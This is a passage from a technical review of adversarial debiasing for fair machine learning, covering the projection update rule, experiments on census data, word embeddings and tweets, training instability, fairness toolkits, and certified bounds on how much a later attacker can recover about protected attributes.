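The last column matters most for equalized odds. In US census data, men are more likely than women to have high incomes, so an adversary that receives Y can predict sex better than chance without using Ŷ, and the predictor cannot prevent this.

The adversary can be simple because its input is small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, in at least some situations, a simple adversary is enough even for a complex predictor. They leave open whether this also holds for continuous attributes.

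### The update rule

Write W for all the predictor's weights, G_P for the gradient of the predictor's loss with respect to W, and G_A for the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The adversary's own weights take an ordinary step that lowers L_A. The predictor's weights take a step in the direction opposite to

G_P − proj(G_P) − α·G_A,

where

proj(G_P) = [(G_P·G_A) / |G_A|²]·G_A

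is the part of G_P that lies along G_A (or zero if G_A is zero). With G_P alone, this would be ordinary training. The term −α·G_A pushes the adversary's loss up, as gradient reversal does. The projection is the new part. It removes from G_P whatever would change the adversary's loss.

With a single weight the projection would be the whole of G_P, so an example needs two. Suppose G_P = (4, 2) and G_A = (1, 1). Then G_P·G_A = 6 and |G_A|² = 2, so the projection is 3·(1, 1) = (3, 3). Subtracting it from G_P leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to G_A. For a small step size η, the losses change by approximately these amounts:

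| Update | Value | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| G_P | (4, 2) | −20η | −6η |
| G_P − G_A | (3, 1) | −14η | −4η |
| G_P − proj(G_P) | (1, −1) | −2η | 0 |
| full rule, α = 0.1 | (0.9, −1.1) | −1.4η | +0.2η |
| full rule, α = 1 | (0, −2) | +4η | +2η |

The second row is gradient reversal with a weight of 1. This update still helps the adversary because G_P has a large component along G_A, and the weight would have to be at least 3 to prevent this. The projection contributes that weight of 3 automatically. In general, the rule is equivalent to gradient reversal with a weight of α + (G_P·G_A)/|G_A|², recalculated at every step. It also makes the predictor learn more slowly. Even without the α term, the predictor's loss falls by only 2η instead of 20η.

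The projection removes an ordinary training step's effect on the adversary's loss, L_A, even when that step would have increased it. L_A therefore rises by about ηα|G_A|² per step, whatever the prediction task requires.

Zhang and colleagues state that with the projection, the predictor never moves in a direction that helps the adversary. This holds exactly only for very small steps along exact gradients. They trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so its steps may not stay perpendicular to G_A. They kept the α term partly because small batches give noisy gradients, which would probably lead a predictor with only the projection to help the adversary.

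### The three propositions

Proposition 1 concerns the point where training ends. It assumes that L_A is smooth, convex in the adversary's weights U (shaped like a bowl) and concave in the predictor's weights W (shaped like a dome). It further assumes that

- some weights W₀ make the predictor give everyone the same output;
- some adversary weights U₀ ignore Ŷ and are the best possible against such a constant predictor;
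- training converges, to W* and U*.

The conclusion is that L_A(W*, U*) = L_A(W*, U₀), so the trained adversary does no better than one that ignores the prediction. The proof is a chain:

L_A(W*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W*, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W*, U₀).

The first inequality holds because the adversary has converged, so U* minimises its loss against W*. The second holds because the predictor has converged. If moving towards W₀ could raise L_A, the update rule would still be moving the predictor. The third holds because U₀ is the best adversary against a constant predictor. The final equality holds because an adversary that ignores Ŷ has the same loss against every predictor. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal.

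The projection prevents the two gradients from cancelling. Under plain gradient reversal, training can stop at a compromise where G_P = λ·G_A. Under the 2018 rule, α·G_A is at right angles to what remains of G_P after the projection, so the weights keep moving until G_A shrinks to zero. In theory, α therefore sets only how fast training removes the dependence. In practice, training ends after a limited number of steps, so α also affects how much of it remains.

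Proposition 2 states that if S is discrete and the best possible adversary that sees only Ŷ still has a cross-entropy loss of H(S), then Ŷ and S are independent, so demographic parity holds. This follows from the entropy argument given earlier. Proposition 3 uses the same argument for equalized odds, where the adversary also sees Y and its loss is H(S | Y). Zhang and colleagues add that both results carry over to continuous attributes, but whether they do depends on the kind of adversary.

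Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks do not satisfy the assumptions of Proposition 1, but argue that any proof needs them. The concavity assumption is even more restrictive than they suggest. Cross-entropy for a discrete attribute cannot be negative, and a function that is concave over all real-valued weights and bounded below must be constant. The assumption can therefore hold in an interesting case only if the weights stay within a limited range. Proposition 1 also doesn't prove what Propositions 2 and 3 require. It shows that the trained adversary gains nothing from Ŷ, but they require that no adversary could. A weak adversary may gain nothing from Ŷ even when a stronger one would.

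### Checking the toy case by hand

The coin-toss simulation described earlier is simple enough to compare with theory. The model takes S and the measurement u as inputs and predicts whether the measurement w is positive.

Given u and S, the best estimate of the hidden quantity v is halfway between them, and w scatters around that estimate with variance 3/2. Hence

P(w > 0 | u, S) = Φ((u + S)/√6),

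where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The logistic curve σ(0.7u + 0.7S) is a close approximation, and it is what ordinary training found. This model predicts a positive w for 50% of cases with S = 0 and 92% of cases with S = 1. The true shares are 50% and 76%, so it exaggerates the difference between the groups.

A model that satisfies demographic parity can use the difference u − S. Given only this difference, S is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so

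P(w > 0 | u − S) = ½Φ((u − S)/√6) + ½Φ((u − S + 2)/√6).

This equals one half at u − S = −1, where its slope is 0.15. The logistic curve with the same midpoint and slope is σ(0.6u − 0.6S + 0.6), which is exactly the model Zhang and colleagues report after adversarial training. The weight on S should therefore, in theory, be negative, and the model now predicts a positive w for 76% of each group. This case is easy, however, because S is binary and the groups differ only by a shift, which a logistic adversary can readily detect from one number.

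### Census incomes

The main experiment used the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the goal. The predictor was a logistic regression that estimated the probability of an income above $50,000. The adversary first sharpened this probability,

m = σ((1 + |c|)·σ⁻¹(Ŷ)),

where σ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a score and c is a learned number. It then computed a score for S,

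b + a₁m + a₂mY + a₃m(1 − Y),

with learned weights b, a₁, a₂ and a₃. When c is large, m is close to 1 for predictions above one half and close to 0 for the rest. The adversary can thus concentrate on the final yes-or-no decisions, which determine the error rates. Adding 1 to |c| stops the adversary from getting stuck at a multiplier of zero, where m would no longer depend on Ŷ.

At first, training ran into local minima, and the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. This may be partly because the adversary's formula has no term for Y alone, so when m is 0 the score is b, whatever the person's true income. If m is always exactly 0 or 1, the adversary cannot distinguish high earners from low earners among people with a negative prediction. Its loss can then reach the full entropy of S only if both sexes receive positive predictions at the same rate, which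 is demographic parity.

Zhang and colleagues improved training by increasing the adversary's influence over time. They set α = √t at training step t and made the step size η proportional to 1/t. Between steps 100 and 10,000, α grows from 10 to 100 while the product αη falls to a tenth, so the steps shrink toward zero instead of diverging.

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The error rates on the test set were:

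| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The gap in false positive rates between women and men shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.3 to 1.1. Much of this came from the model wrongly labelling more low-earning women as high earners and more high-earning men as low earners.

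Neither remaining gap was statistically significant (p = 0.25 for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives). For false negatives, this is only weak evidence that the gap is small, because the test set had only 590 high-earning women. A 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from roughly 3 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with the adversary and one without, so the experiment doesn't measure variation between runs.

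Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell compared their results with those of Beutel and colleagues' 2017 encoder, for which they list remaining gaps between the groups of 14.7 points in false positive rate and 7.0 in false negative rate. The earlier model had much lower false negative rates in both groups. The two studies used different predictors and had different aims, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new update rule.

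### Word embeddings and a real-valued attribute

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Embeddings can solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "man is to woman as he is to ?", one computes woman + he − man and finds the word whose vector is nearest to the result. The same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes found in the training text.

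Zhang and colleagues used a standard set of analogies from Google and word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Following Bolukbasi and colleagues, they took the differences between the vectors of ten pairs of male and female words and used the main direction these differences shared as a gender direction, g. The protected attribute S was the component of the correct answer's vector along g. It was therefore a real number, although the underlying idea of gender was binary.

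The predictor had a single learned vector, r. It computed the usual analogy vector q and removed part of it:

Ŷ = q − r(r·q).

If r has length 1, this removes everything along r. The linear adversary predicted S as a weighted sum of the entries of Ŷ. Without the adversary, r had length 0.82 and was nearly perpendicular to g (r·g = 0.08). With the adversary, r had length 0.96 and r·g rose to 0.55. Zhang and colleagues had expected r to end up close to g or −g, and described the result as highly correlated with g.

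The removal of g was far from complete. If q lies along g and has length 1, the component of Ŷ along g is

1 − (r·g)² = 1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70,

so about 70% of it remains. Even so, the adversary may have failed as intended. A linear adversary can use any direction in Ŷ that is correlated with S, and the numbers in an embedding are correlated with one another. To defeat it, r has to point along the covariance between q and S, which generally differs from g. The value 0.55 shows that the component along g largely survived, but cannot reveal whether the adversary could still predict S.

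For the published example, "he is to she as doctor is to ?", the nearest answers were nurse, nanny and fiancée before debiasing, and nurse, obstetrician and pediatrician afterwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute nurse staying first to its already being the nearest neighbour of doctor in these embeddings. The debiased model still completed "man is to woman as he is to ?" with "she". These examples are suggestive, but they do not measure how often stereotyped answers disappeared.

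In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg argued that removing a gender direction mostly hides bias, because words with similar stereotypes stay close together. They expected adversarial debiasing to be equally superficial but did not test it. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, ran Gonen and Goldberg's tests on a small embedding of 1,312 words from Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. In Kenna's version, the adversary changed the embedding itself and predicted each word's component along the difference between "he" and "she". One test sorted the 200 most male and 200 most female words into two clusters, where 50% accuracy would mean that no trace of the original split remained. Another measured how well a word's neighbours predicted its original bias.

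| Embedding | Clustering accuracy | Correlation between neighbours and original bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 0.884 |
| Gender direction removed | 88.9% | 0.693 |
| Trained against an adversary | 66% | 0.431 |

The adversary removed much more than the linear method, though not everything. Besides the tiny corpus, the comparison has the weakness that the embedding trained against the adversary received another 750 passes through the text, so some of the change may come from the additional training. Kenna also notes that this approach requires the original corpus, which is not public for the Google News embeddings that Gonen and Goldberg tested.

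### Unstable training

Zhang and colleagues described their method as "hard to get right and often touchy", and said that badly chosen settings make training diverge quickly. Later users had similar trouble. *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to the Fairlearn toolkit's implementation, warns of divergence, of gradients that become too small when the adversary is far better than the predictor, and of mode collapse, in which the predictor gives everyone the same answer.

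The guide's own examples on the Adult data illustrate the difficulty. With nearly default settings and one pass through the data, the model gave the positive label to 98% of women and 48% of men. This gap of about 49 points is much larger than the 17 points for an ordinary network on the same data in Han, Chi and colleagues' *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods. A second example used a growing α, a falling step size and up to ten passes. The gap fell to 13 points with 80% accuracy, but it reversed direction, with 74% of women and 87% of men receiving the positive label. Training was set to stop early if the gap fell below 3 points, which never happened.

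Han and colleagues' benchmark covers 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets, all with binary attributes. Adjusting the trade-off weight gave predictable control over the balance between accuracy and fairness for most methods, but not for adversarial debiasing. The benchmark used gradient reversal, which the group chose because it was more stable, so the problem is not limited to the projection rule.

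*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes a smaller comparison, on the Adult data, of adversarial debiasing with two methods that add a penalty for unfairness directly to the predictor's loss. The adversarial models had a demographic parity gap of 16.3 points, give or take 7.5 between runs, which is about the gap Han and colleagues found with no debiasing. The penalty methods had gaps of 1.3 and 2.1 points, varied by less than one point, and were slightly more accurate. The researchers behind the 2025 comparison may have tuned the adversary less carefully than their own method, because it was a baseline they wanted to beat, but its large variation is consistent with the other reports.

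Raising the trade-off weight does not reliably increase fairness. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) describes a recommender system in which the best weight was 0.001. At 0.1, training became unstable, and both the accuracy and the demographic parity score of the recommendations got worse.

Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, faced this problem with a real-valued variable. They wanted to estimate how forest cover in West Africa changes with distance from a road, using a model that detects forest in satellite images. If the model's errors depend on that distance, the estimate will be wrong, so they trained the model against an adversary to make its errors unrelated to S, the logarithm of the distance. Over 100 runs with 10,000 labelled points each, the estimates centred on the true value, whereas an ordinary model exaggerated the relationship.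 Most individual runs improved on the ordinary model, but sometimes that model, or the hand-labelled points alone, gave a better estimate. They suspect that the adversary makes the gradient of the loss less smooth.

They also identified a danger in setting α too high. Their linear adversary predicts the errors from S, so the predictor can raise the adversary's loss by making larger random errors. Predicting by coin flip, for example, would satisfy the constraint but be useless. An adversary that predicts S from the model's output is less vulnerable to this, because the best such adversary's squared error never exceeds the variance of S.

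### Steadier adversaries and simpler penalties

Most practical advice concerns how fast the two models learn relative to each other. The advice in AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator*, part of a library for language models, is to use small steps for both models and small initial weights for the adversary, so that the predictor does not adapt to a bad adversary. If the predictor hides the attribute too well, the advice is to raise the adversary's learning rate. Fairlearn found networks with one hidden layer easier to train than deeper ones on some tabular data, and advises checking validation results every few steps.

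Other researchers changed the adversary or its weight. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained several adversaries and encouraged them to learn different internal features, so that the main model could not evade them all in the same way. They report less bias and more stable training than standard adversarial methods. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) replaces the fixed trade-off weight with one that changes after every pass through the data, in proportion to the remaining fairness gap. It also builds the classifier from smooth spline curves, which limit how abruptly its output can change.

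Google's engineers tried an adversary on a production system and then gave it up. Beutel, Chen and colleagues, in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, worked on a classifier that flags content for breaking a product's rules. Its false positive rate was 1.44 times as high for one group of users as for everyone else. An adversary reading the last hidden layer reduced the ratio to 1.04, but training was unstable. The team replaced it with a penalty proportional to the absolute correlation between Ŷ and S among items that did not break the rules:

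L_P + λ·|corr(Ŷ, S)|.

This brought the ratio to 1.05 and trained reliably. The penalty doesn't need to be balanced against an adversary, but it can be zero while other kinds of dependence remain. The team acknowledged that minimising the penalty does not provably give equal error rates.

*Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) replaces the correlation penalty with one based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of predictions within each group with their similarity across groups. With a suitable measure of similarity, the discrepancy is zero only when both groups have the same distribution of predictions. On the Adult data, the correlation penalty could not bring the gap in false positive rates below 2 points, while the new penalty brought it below 1 point with accuracy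 above 83%. In a production classifier, the ratio of false positive rates was 2.82 with the new penalty and 5.22 with the old one. As written, the new penalty compares two groups, so it does not apply directly to an attribute such as age.

### What the toolkits implement

The implementations differ in ways that matter for real-valued attributes.

| | Fairlearn | AIF360 | AllenNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
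| Protected attribute | binary, categorical or real-valued | groups | real-valued score along a bias direction |
| Adversary for a real-valued attribute | least-squares | none | regression |
| Default trade-off weight | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

AIF360, a Python fairness toolkit, has two versions of the method. The original accepts exactly one privileged and one unprivileged group, and uses the adversary from the census experiment, scored by cross-entropy. That adversary always receives the true outcome Y, so users cannot select demographic parity. The newer version, *AdversarialDebiasing*, handles several attributes by treating each combination of values as a group. It also lets users choose between a fixed weight α and the growing weight α = √t.

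The original version also calculates the projection separately for each block of weights, such as a layer's weight matrix, instead of once for all the weights. The result is still at right angles to G_A, but this approach discards more of G_P. The extreme case is the constant added in the output layer, which is a block with only one number. The projection removes its entire prediction gradient, so only the adversary's term changes it.

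Fairlearn is the most flexible of the three. Its *AdversarialFairnessClassifier* and *AdversarialFairnessRegressor* both support demographic parity and equalized odds, and both accept one or more real-valued attributes. Fairlearn chooses the adversary's loss based on the data type. It treats decimal numbers as continuous and uses a least-squares loss, but treats whole numbers with more than two distinct values as categories. How a user stores age therefore determines what the adversary can detect. The adversary outputs a single estimate if ages are stored as decimals, such as 42.0, but a probability for every age in the data if they are stored as whole numbers, such as 42. With these probabilities, it can detect changes in the spread or shape of the distribution, but it has to learn each age separately, with no information that 42 is close to 43.

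## What a new attacker can still recover, 2018 to 2026

An organisation that publishes a debiased representation cannot control what others train on it. Chouldechova and Roth warned in 2018 that later users might recover the protected attribute if their models were more powerful than those used to hide it. Researchers usually check for this by training a new attacker after debiasing has ended. They freeze the encoder, compute Z for people whose S is known, train the attacker to predict S from Z, and test it on other people. If the attacker predicts S better than the best guess made without Z, the representation leaks information about S.

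### Why the adversary's own score misleads

When an adversary performs at chance, the representation may still contain the protected attribute. The adversary may be too simple, or it may have had too little training, since it often gets only one update per encoder update. Its inputs also keep changing, because each encoder update is meant to make the adversary's current weights predict poorly.

The last problem arises even in a system with two weights. Code S as +1 or −1, let the representation be Z = cS, and let the adversary estimate the probability that S = +1 as σ(aZ). Under gradient reversal with λ = 1, very small steps and no prediction task, the weights change at the rates

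da/dt = c·σ(−ac) and dc/dt = −a·σ(−ac).

It follows that a² + c² never changes, so the pair (a, c) circles the point (0, 0), where Z would carry no information, without getting closer to it. The adversary is right about everyone for part of each cycle and wrong about everyone for the rest. If the circle is small, the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%. A new attacker would be right about everyone at almost any moment, because the groups differ whenever c is not zero.

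### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, compared the two scores on tweets. For race, they used 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets from a corpus in which each author's race was inferred from location and wording. For gender and age, they used 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets from 436 people. Annotators had taken these people's gender and age from LinkedIn profiles, and age was split into two groups, 18–34 and 35 or over.

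The encoder read each tweet word by word and predicted either its sentiment, which the pair derived from emojis they had then deleted, or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time for every target and every protected attribute. The adversary, with one hidden layer of 300 units, trained through gradient reversal with λ = 1, and its accuracy settled around 50%. The new attacker did better in every case:

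| Target | Protected attribute | New attacker, ordinary encoder | New attacker, debiased encoder | Accuracy on the target, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

If leakage is measured as accuracy above 50%, adversarial training removed 59% of it in the first row but only 16% in the gender row. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same tweets, so neither extra capacity nor extra data explains its success. On 166,000 tweets not used in the debiasing, the attacker predicted race with 59.7% accuracy instead of 56.0%.

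Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder leaked the attribute even on its own training tweets. Attackers trained and tested on those tweets scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, but would have scored about 50% if the encoder had merely memorised how to hide the attribute in them. Rare words may partly explain the leakage, because the encoder has few chances to adjust to them during training. The tweets that attackers classified consistently contained rarer words than those on which attackers disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg also swapped parts between a leaky encoder and a better-protected one, and found that most of the leakage came from the layer that combines the words, and less from the vectors for individual words.

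Next they strengthened the adversary in three ways.

- **More hidden units.** With 8,000 units, gender leakage fell from 58.5% to 55.4%. With 500 units, age leakage fell from 57.3% to 54.3%, but with 5,000 it rose to 60.2%, about the level with no adversary. For race and sentiment, no larger adversary beat the original.
- **A higher trade-off weight.** At λ = 5, age leakage fell to 53.2%, and accuracy on the target fell to 69.0%. For race and sentiment, λ = 3 raised leakage to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the model no longer learned sentiment at all.
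- **Several adversaries at once.** Five adversaries with different starting weights reduced race leakage to 54.8%, though two did worse than one. With ten, the encoder could not learn its main task.

When the pair made race and sentiment correlated in the training data, the attacker predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Larger adversaries worked less well, and the attacker reached 63.8% to 69.4%. No setting removed race from the representation. Small differences between settings mean little, because the sampling error with 10,000 test tweets is about half a percentage point. The race labels depend partly on the tweets' wording, which makes race unusually easy to recover from these texts.

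### A bound on every later classifier

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, asked how unfair a later classifier could be, given what an adversary can recover. Their method is known as LAFTR. For a yes-or-no adversary a and a binary S, define its advantage as

adv(a) = P(a(Z) = 1 | S = 1) − P(a(Z) = 1 | S = 0).

This is zero for guessing and 1 for an adversary that is always right. Their theorem states that every yes-or-no classifier g that uses only Z satisfies

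|P(g(Z) = 1 | S = 1) − P(g(Z) = 1 | S = 0)| ≤ max over a of adv(a).

The proof uses the classifier g as an adversary that guesses S. The guess is g if g gives more positive predictions to the group with S = 1, and 1 − g otherwise. Its advantage equals g's demographic parity gap, so the best adversary's advantage is at least as large as that gap. This is Edwards and Storkey's bound with the maximum taken over all classifiers instead of one type. For equalized odds, the bound applies to the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

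An engineer cannot compute the maximum, however. A trained adversary is only one candidate, so its advantage is a lower estimate of the maximum, and a later classifier can have a larger gap. On balanced data, the advantage is twice the accuracy minus 1. In the tweet experiment, the adversary's final accuracy for race and sentiment was 49.0%, or 51.0% with its guesses reversed, which suggests a maximum gap of 2 points. The new attacker, which is also a classifier on Z, had a gap of 12 points on the original test tweets and about 19 on the unseen ones. These gaps are also lower estimates, since another attacker might do better.

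Madras and colleagues tested how well their representations transferred to new tasks on insurance records of about 60,000 patients, where S was age split at 70. They trained an encoder against an adversary, froze the encoder, and trained ordinary classifiers to predict ten kinds of insurance claim from Z. LAFTR gave the smallest equalized odds gap on seven of the ten tasks, and its average gap was about 20% smaller than that of classifiers trained on the raw data. An adversary that received only the prediction Ŷ, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, gave little protection on new tasks. A new attacker could still predict the age group from LAFTR's representation with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% from an ordinary representation and about 74% from always guessing the larger group.

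### Which attacker to use

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this kind in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. Their attacker automatically searched over many model types and settings. They applied it to representations from eight debiasing methods on six datasets, with binary attributes, 15 random splits and a range of trade-off weights, which took about 110,000 searches in total. For methods that add randomness to Z or round it coarsely, the attacker's performance fell to near chance as the weight increased. For the other methods, including gradient reversal, it stayed well above chance at many or all weights.

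They offer a theoretical reason. If an encoder never gives two different inputs the same representation, nothing is lost, so Z contains exactly as much information about S as X does:

I(Z; S) = I(X; S),

where I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. Cerrato and colleagues apply this to networks with one-to-one activation functions such as tanh. The whole layer must be one-to-one, though, and a layer whose weights are all zero is not. Randomness, coarse rounding and activations such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, all escape the theorem, although gradient reversal with ReLU did not consistently remove the attribute either. The theorem also does not say how hard the remaining information is to extract. An encoder could scramble S so thoroughly that no practical attacker would find it.

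No single type of attacker is always the strongest, so *TEMPER* (2026), a study of face recognition, reports the highest score among several attackers. On the original face representations, an attacker that compared each face with its nearest neighbours was best at recovering gender, while a neural network was best at recovering ethnicity. The neural network was the strongest in 127 of 196 tests of earlier removal methods, so relying on it alone would have understated leakage in the other 69.

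The best defence can also depend on the attacker. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020), which studied shortcuts in a language dataset rather than personal characteristics, found that training against a non-linear adversary left less for a non-linear attacker to recover, but a linear adversary worked better against a linear attacker. *FairNVT* (2026), which tested random noise, found that the hidden attribute was easier to recover when attackers averaged 5 or 50 noisy copies of the same representation. An organisation that relies on noise should therefore not release a new noisy copy on every request.

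### Leakage without unfair predictions

A leaky representation can still support fair predictions, because the prediction head may not use the attribute. Han and colleagues measured both leakage and fairness in their 2021 work on diverse adversaries. They predicted sentiment from tweets in two varieties of American English, using a fixed, pretrained encoder followed by two trainable layers. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in one variety were happy and 80% in the other were sad, while the test data were balanced. Three adversaries took the last hidden layer as input, and a penalty kept them diverse by pushing their internal features toward right angles to one another. The table gives averages over ten runs. The gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of happy tweets correctly identified. Han and colleagues measured leakage with a linear attacker.

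| Training | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Leakage from the hidden layer | Leakage from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The diverse adversaries reduced the gap by almost three-quarters and roughly halved its variation between runs compared with the other adversarial methods, but they barely changed what a linear attacker could recover from the hidden layer. The adversaries had three layers each, so a lack of capacity cannot explain this. Han and colleagues partly blame the fixed encoder and think it would have to be trained against the adversary too. Their method has no guarantee, and the evidence for it is the measured gap on one dataset.

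Cerrato and colleagues found the same pattern with gradient reversal on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. The decisions were fair, but the representation leaked the protected attribute. They add that when S and Y are correlated, a poor classifier also looks fair because it barely distinguishes between people. Leakage also does not show that a model relies on the attribute. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), a model trained on balanced images leaked the attribute about as much as models trained on biased ones, yet was much more accurate for its worst-served group. But *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) reports that representations with more leakage also led to more discrimination on a credit dataset.

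Leakage therefore matters less to a lender that publishes only its decisions than to one that shares Z. The definition of fairness matters too. Equalized odds allows predictions to reveal S through Y, and an attacker that beats chance across the whole population may have learned nothing more. In the opposite case, an attacker at chance across the whole population may still succeed among people with the same outcome. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that for linear attackers these two kinds of protection conflict. Take any linear score computed from Z. If it reveals nothing about S among people with the same outcome, its average depends only on Y. Call the averages m₀ and m₁. Across everyone with S = s, the average is then

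m₀ + (m₁ − m₀)·P(Y = 1 | S = s).

This can be the same for both groups only if Y is equally common in both, or if m₁ = m₀, in which case the average score is the same for both outcomes.

He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as Y and the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment, as S. They used a formula called LEACE, which makes the average representation equal in both groups and involves no adversary. Afterwards, attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The data had looked safe because an attacker that received only Z did worse than one that knew only the diagnosis. A version of the formula that works within each diagnosis restored most of the accuracy lost with LEACE and leaked about as much among patients with the same diagnosis.

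### Certificates from a finite set of representations

A certificate is an upper limit on the unfairness of any classifier trained on Z. It can only apply to a particular population, because *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every possible distribution of the data. The data producer therefore needs a sample from that population.

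*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) allows Z only a finite number of values, so it does not need to train an adversary. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same representation. In each cell, the best adversary guesses the group whose members are more likely to land there. In the earlier example, 60% of women and 40% of men have the value a, and everyone else has b. The best adversary guesses "woman" for a and "man" for b, and is right for 60% of each group. Its advantage is 20 points, so no classifier on this representation can have a demographic parity gap above 20 points.

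With real data the proportions are uncertain, so the method adds safety margins in three steps:

1. Estimate each group's share of the population, with confidence limits.
2. Count the people from each group in every cell, using data that did not train the tree, and calculate an upper limit on the best adversary's performance there.
3. Average these limits over a further sample and add a margin for sampling error.

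If B is the upper limit on the adversary's accuracy averaged over the two groups, every classifier's gap is at most 2B − 1. Jovanović and colleagues set the confidence level at 95%. The certificate holds if the data are independent samples from the population where others will use the representation. It covers later classifiers of any type, including those built to discriminate.

On the insurance data, with age in two groups, a classifier trained on one representation had 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points. The certified limit on the gap was 39.1 points. Another 24 classifiers, half of them trained to be as unfair as possible, all stayed below that limit. Across the main experiments, the most accurate FARE classifiers were at most 1.5 points less accurate than a model with no fairness constraint. The certificates became much looser when representations were used for new tasks. Where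 the measured gap was at most 20 points, the certified limit was between 48 and 73.

### A limit chosen in advance

FARE calculates a limit on the gap after training. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose one beforehand by setting a maximum gap ε and a probability δ of exceeding it. The paper's method, FRG, trains an encoder that is predicted to meet the limit. It then trains a separate adversary on the frozen encoder and measures that adversary's gap on data reserved for this test. From these measurements, it uses Student's t-test to calculate an upper confidence limit for the gap. If this is at most ε, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. It does not try again with another encoder, because repeated attempts would make an unfair one more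 likely to pass by luck.

The experiments covered three datasets, with δ = 0.1 and 20 runs per setting. FRG kept the gap below ε in at least 90% of runs, including when the later task was to predict S itself, and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Most of the six comparison methods, including LAFTR, exceeded the limit more often, even though Luo and colleagues had tuned them to meet it on validation data. FARE also met the limits but usually gave less accurate predictions. Twenty runs are a coarse test of a 10% failure rate, since a method with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%.

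Strict limits left little useful information. On the Adult census data with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, the best settings gave an average AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The guarantee assumes that the data are independent samples from one population, that there are enough of them for the t-test, and that the adversary is the best possible. LAFTR has the same weakness in its reliance on the last assumption. FRG's adversary is more reliable than one trained while the encoder is still changing, but if a stronger attacker exists, the calculated limit is too low. The group tried to remove this assumption with a bound based on mutual information, but the bound was too loose to leave a useful representation. FARE avoids the assumption, but its representation is coarser as a result.

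### What the guarantees say about age in years

None of these guarantees directly covers a real-valued attribute. LAFTR's theorem compares two groups, and *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) notes that LAFTR cannot handle non-binary attributes. In principle the theorem's inequality applies to any two ages, but few datasets have enough people of each exact age to train an adversary on every pair.

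FARE and FRG both extend to several groups, so a user could divide age into bands. FARE would calculate a certificate for every pair of bands and split the permitted error among them. Ten bands make 45 pairs, so each certificate would need about 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, based only on data from the people in its two bands. FRG would need 100 confidence intervals. The limits would be looser and would still not cover differences within a band. Kong and colleagues handle continuous attributes without bands by using a different family of distances between distributions.

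Luo and colleagues also suggest extending FRG to numerical predictions by limiting the covariance between S and Z, but zero covariance is the weakest of the three conditions for independence. The entropy argument of Louppe and colleagues covers full independence from a real-valued S, but like LAFTR's theorem, it concerns the best possible adversary.

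## Why predicting a real number is a weaker test, 2019 to 2021

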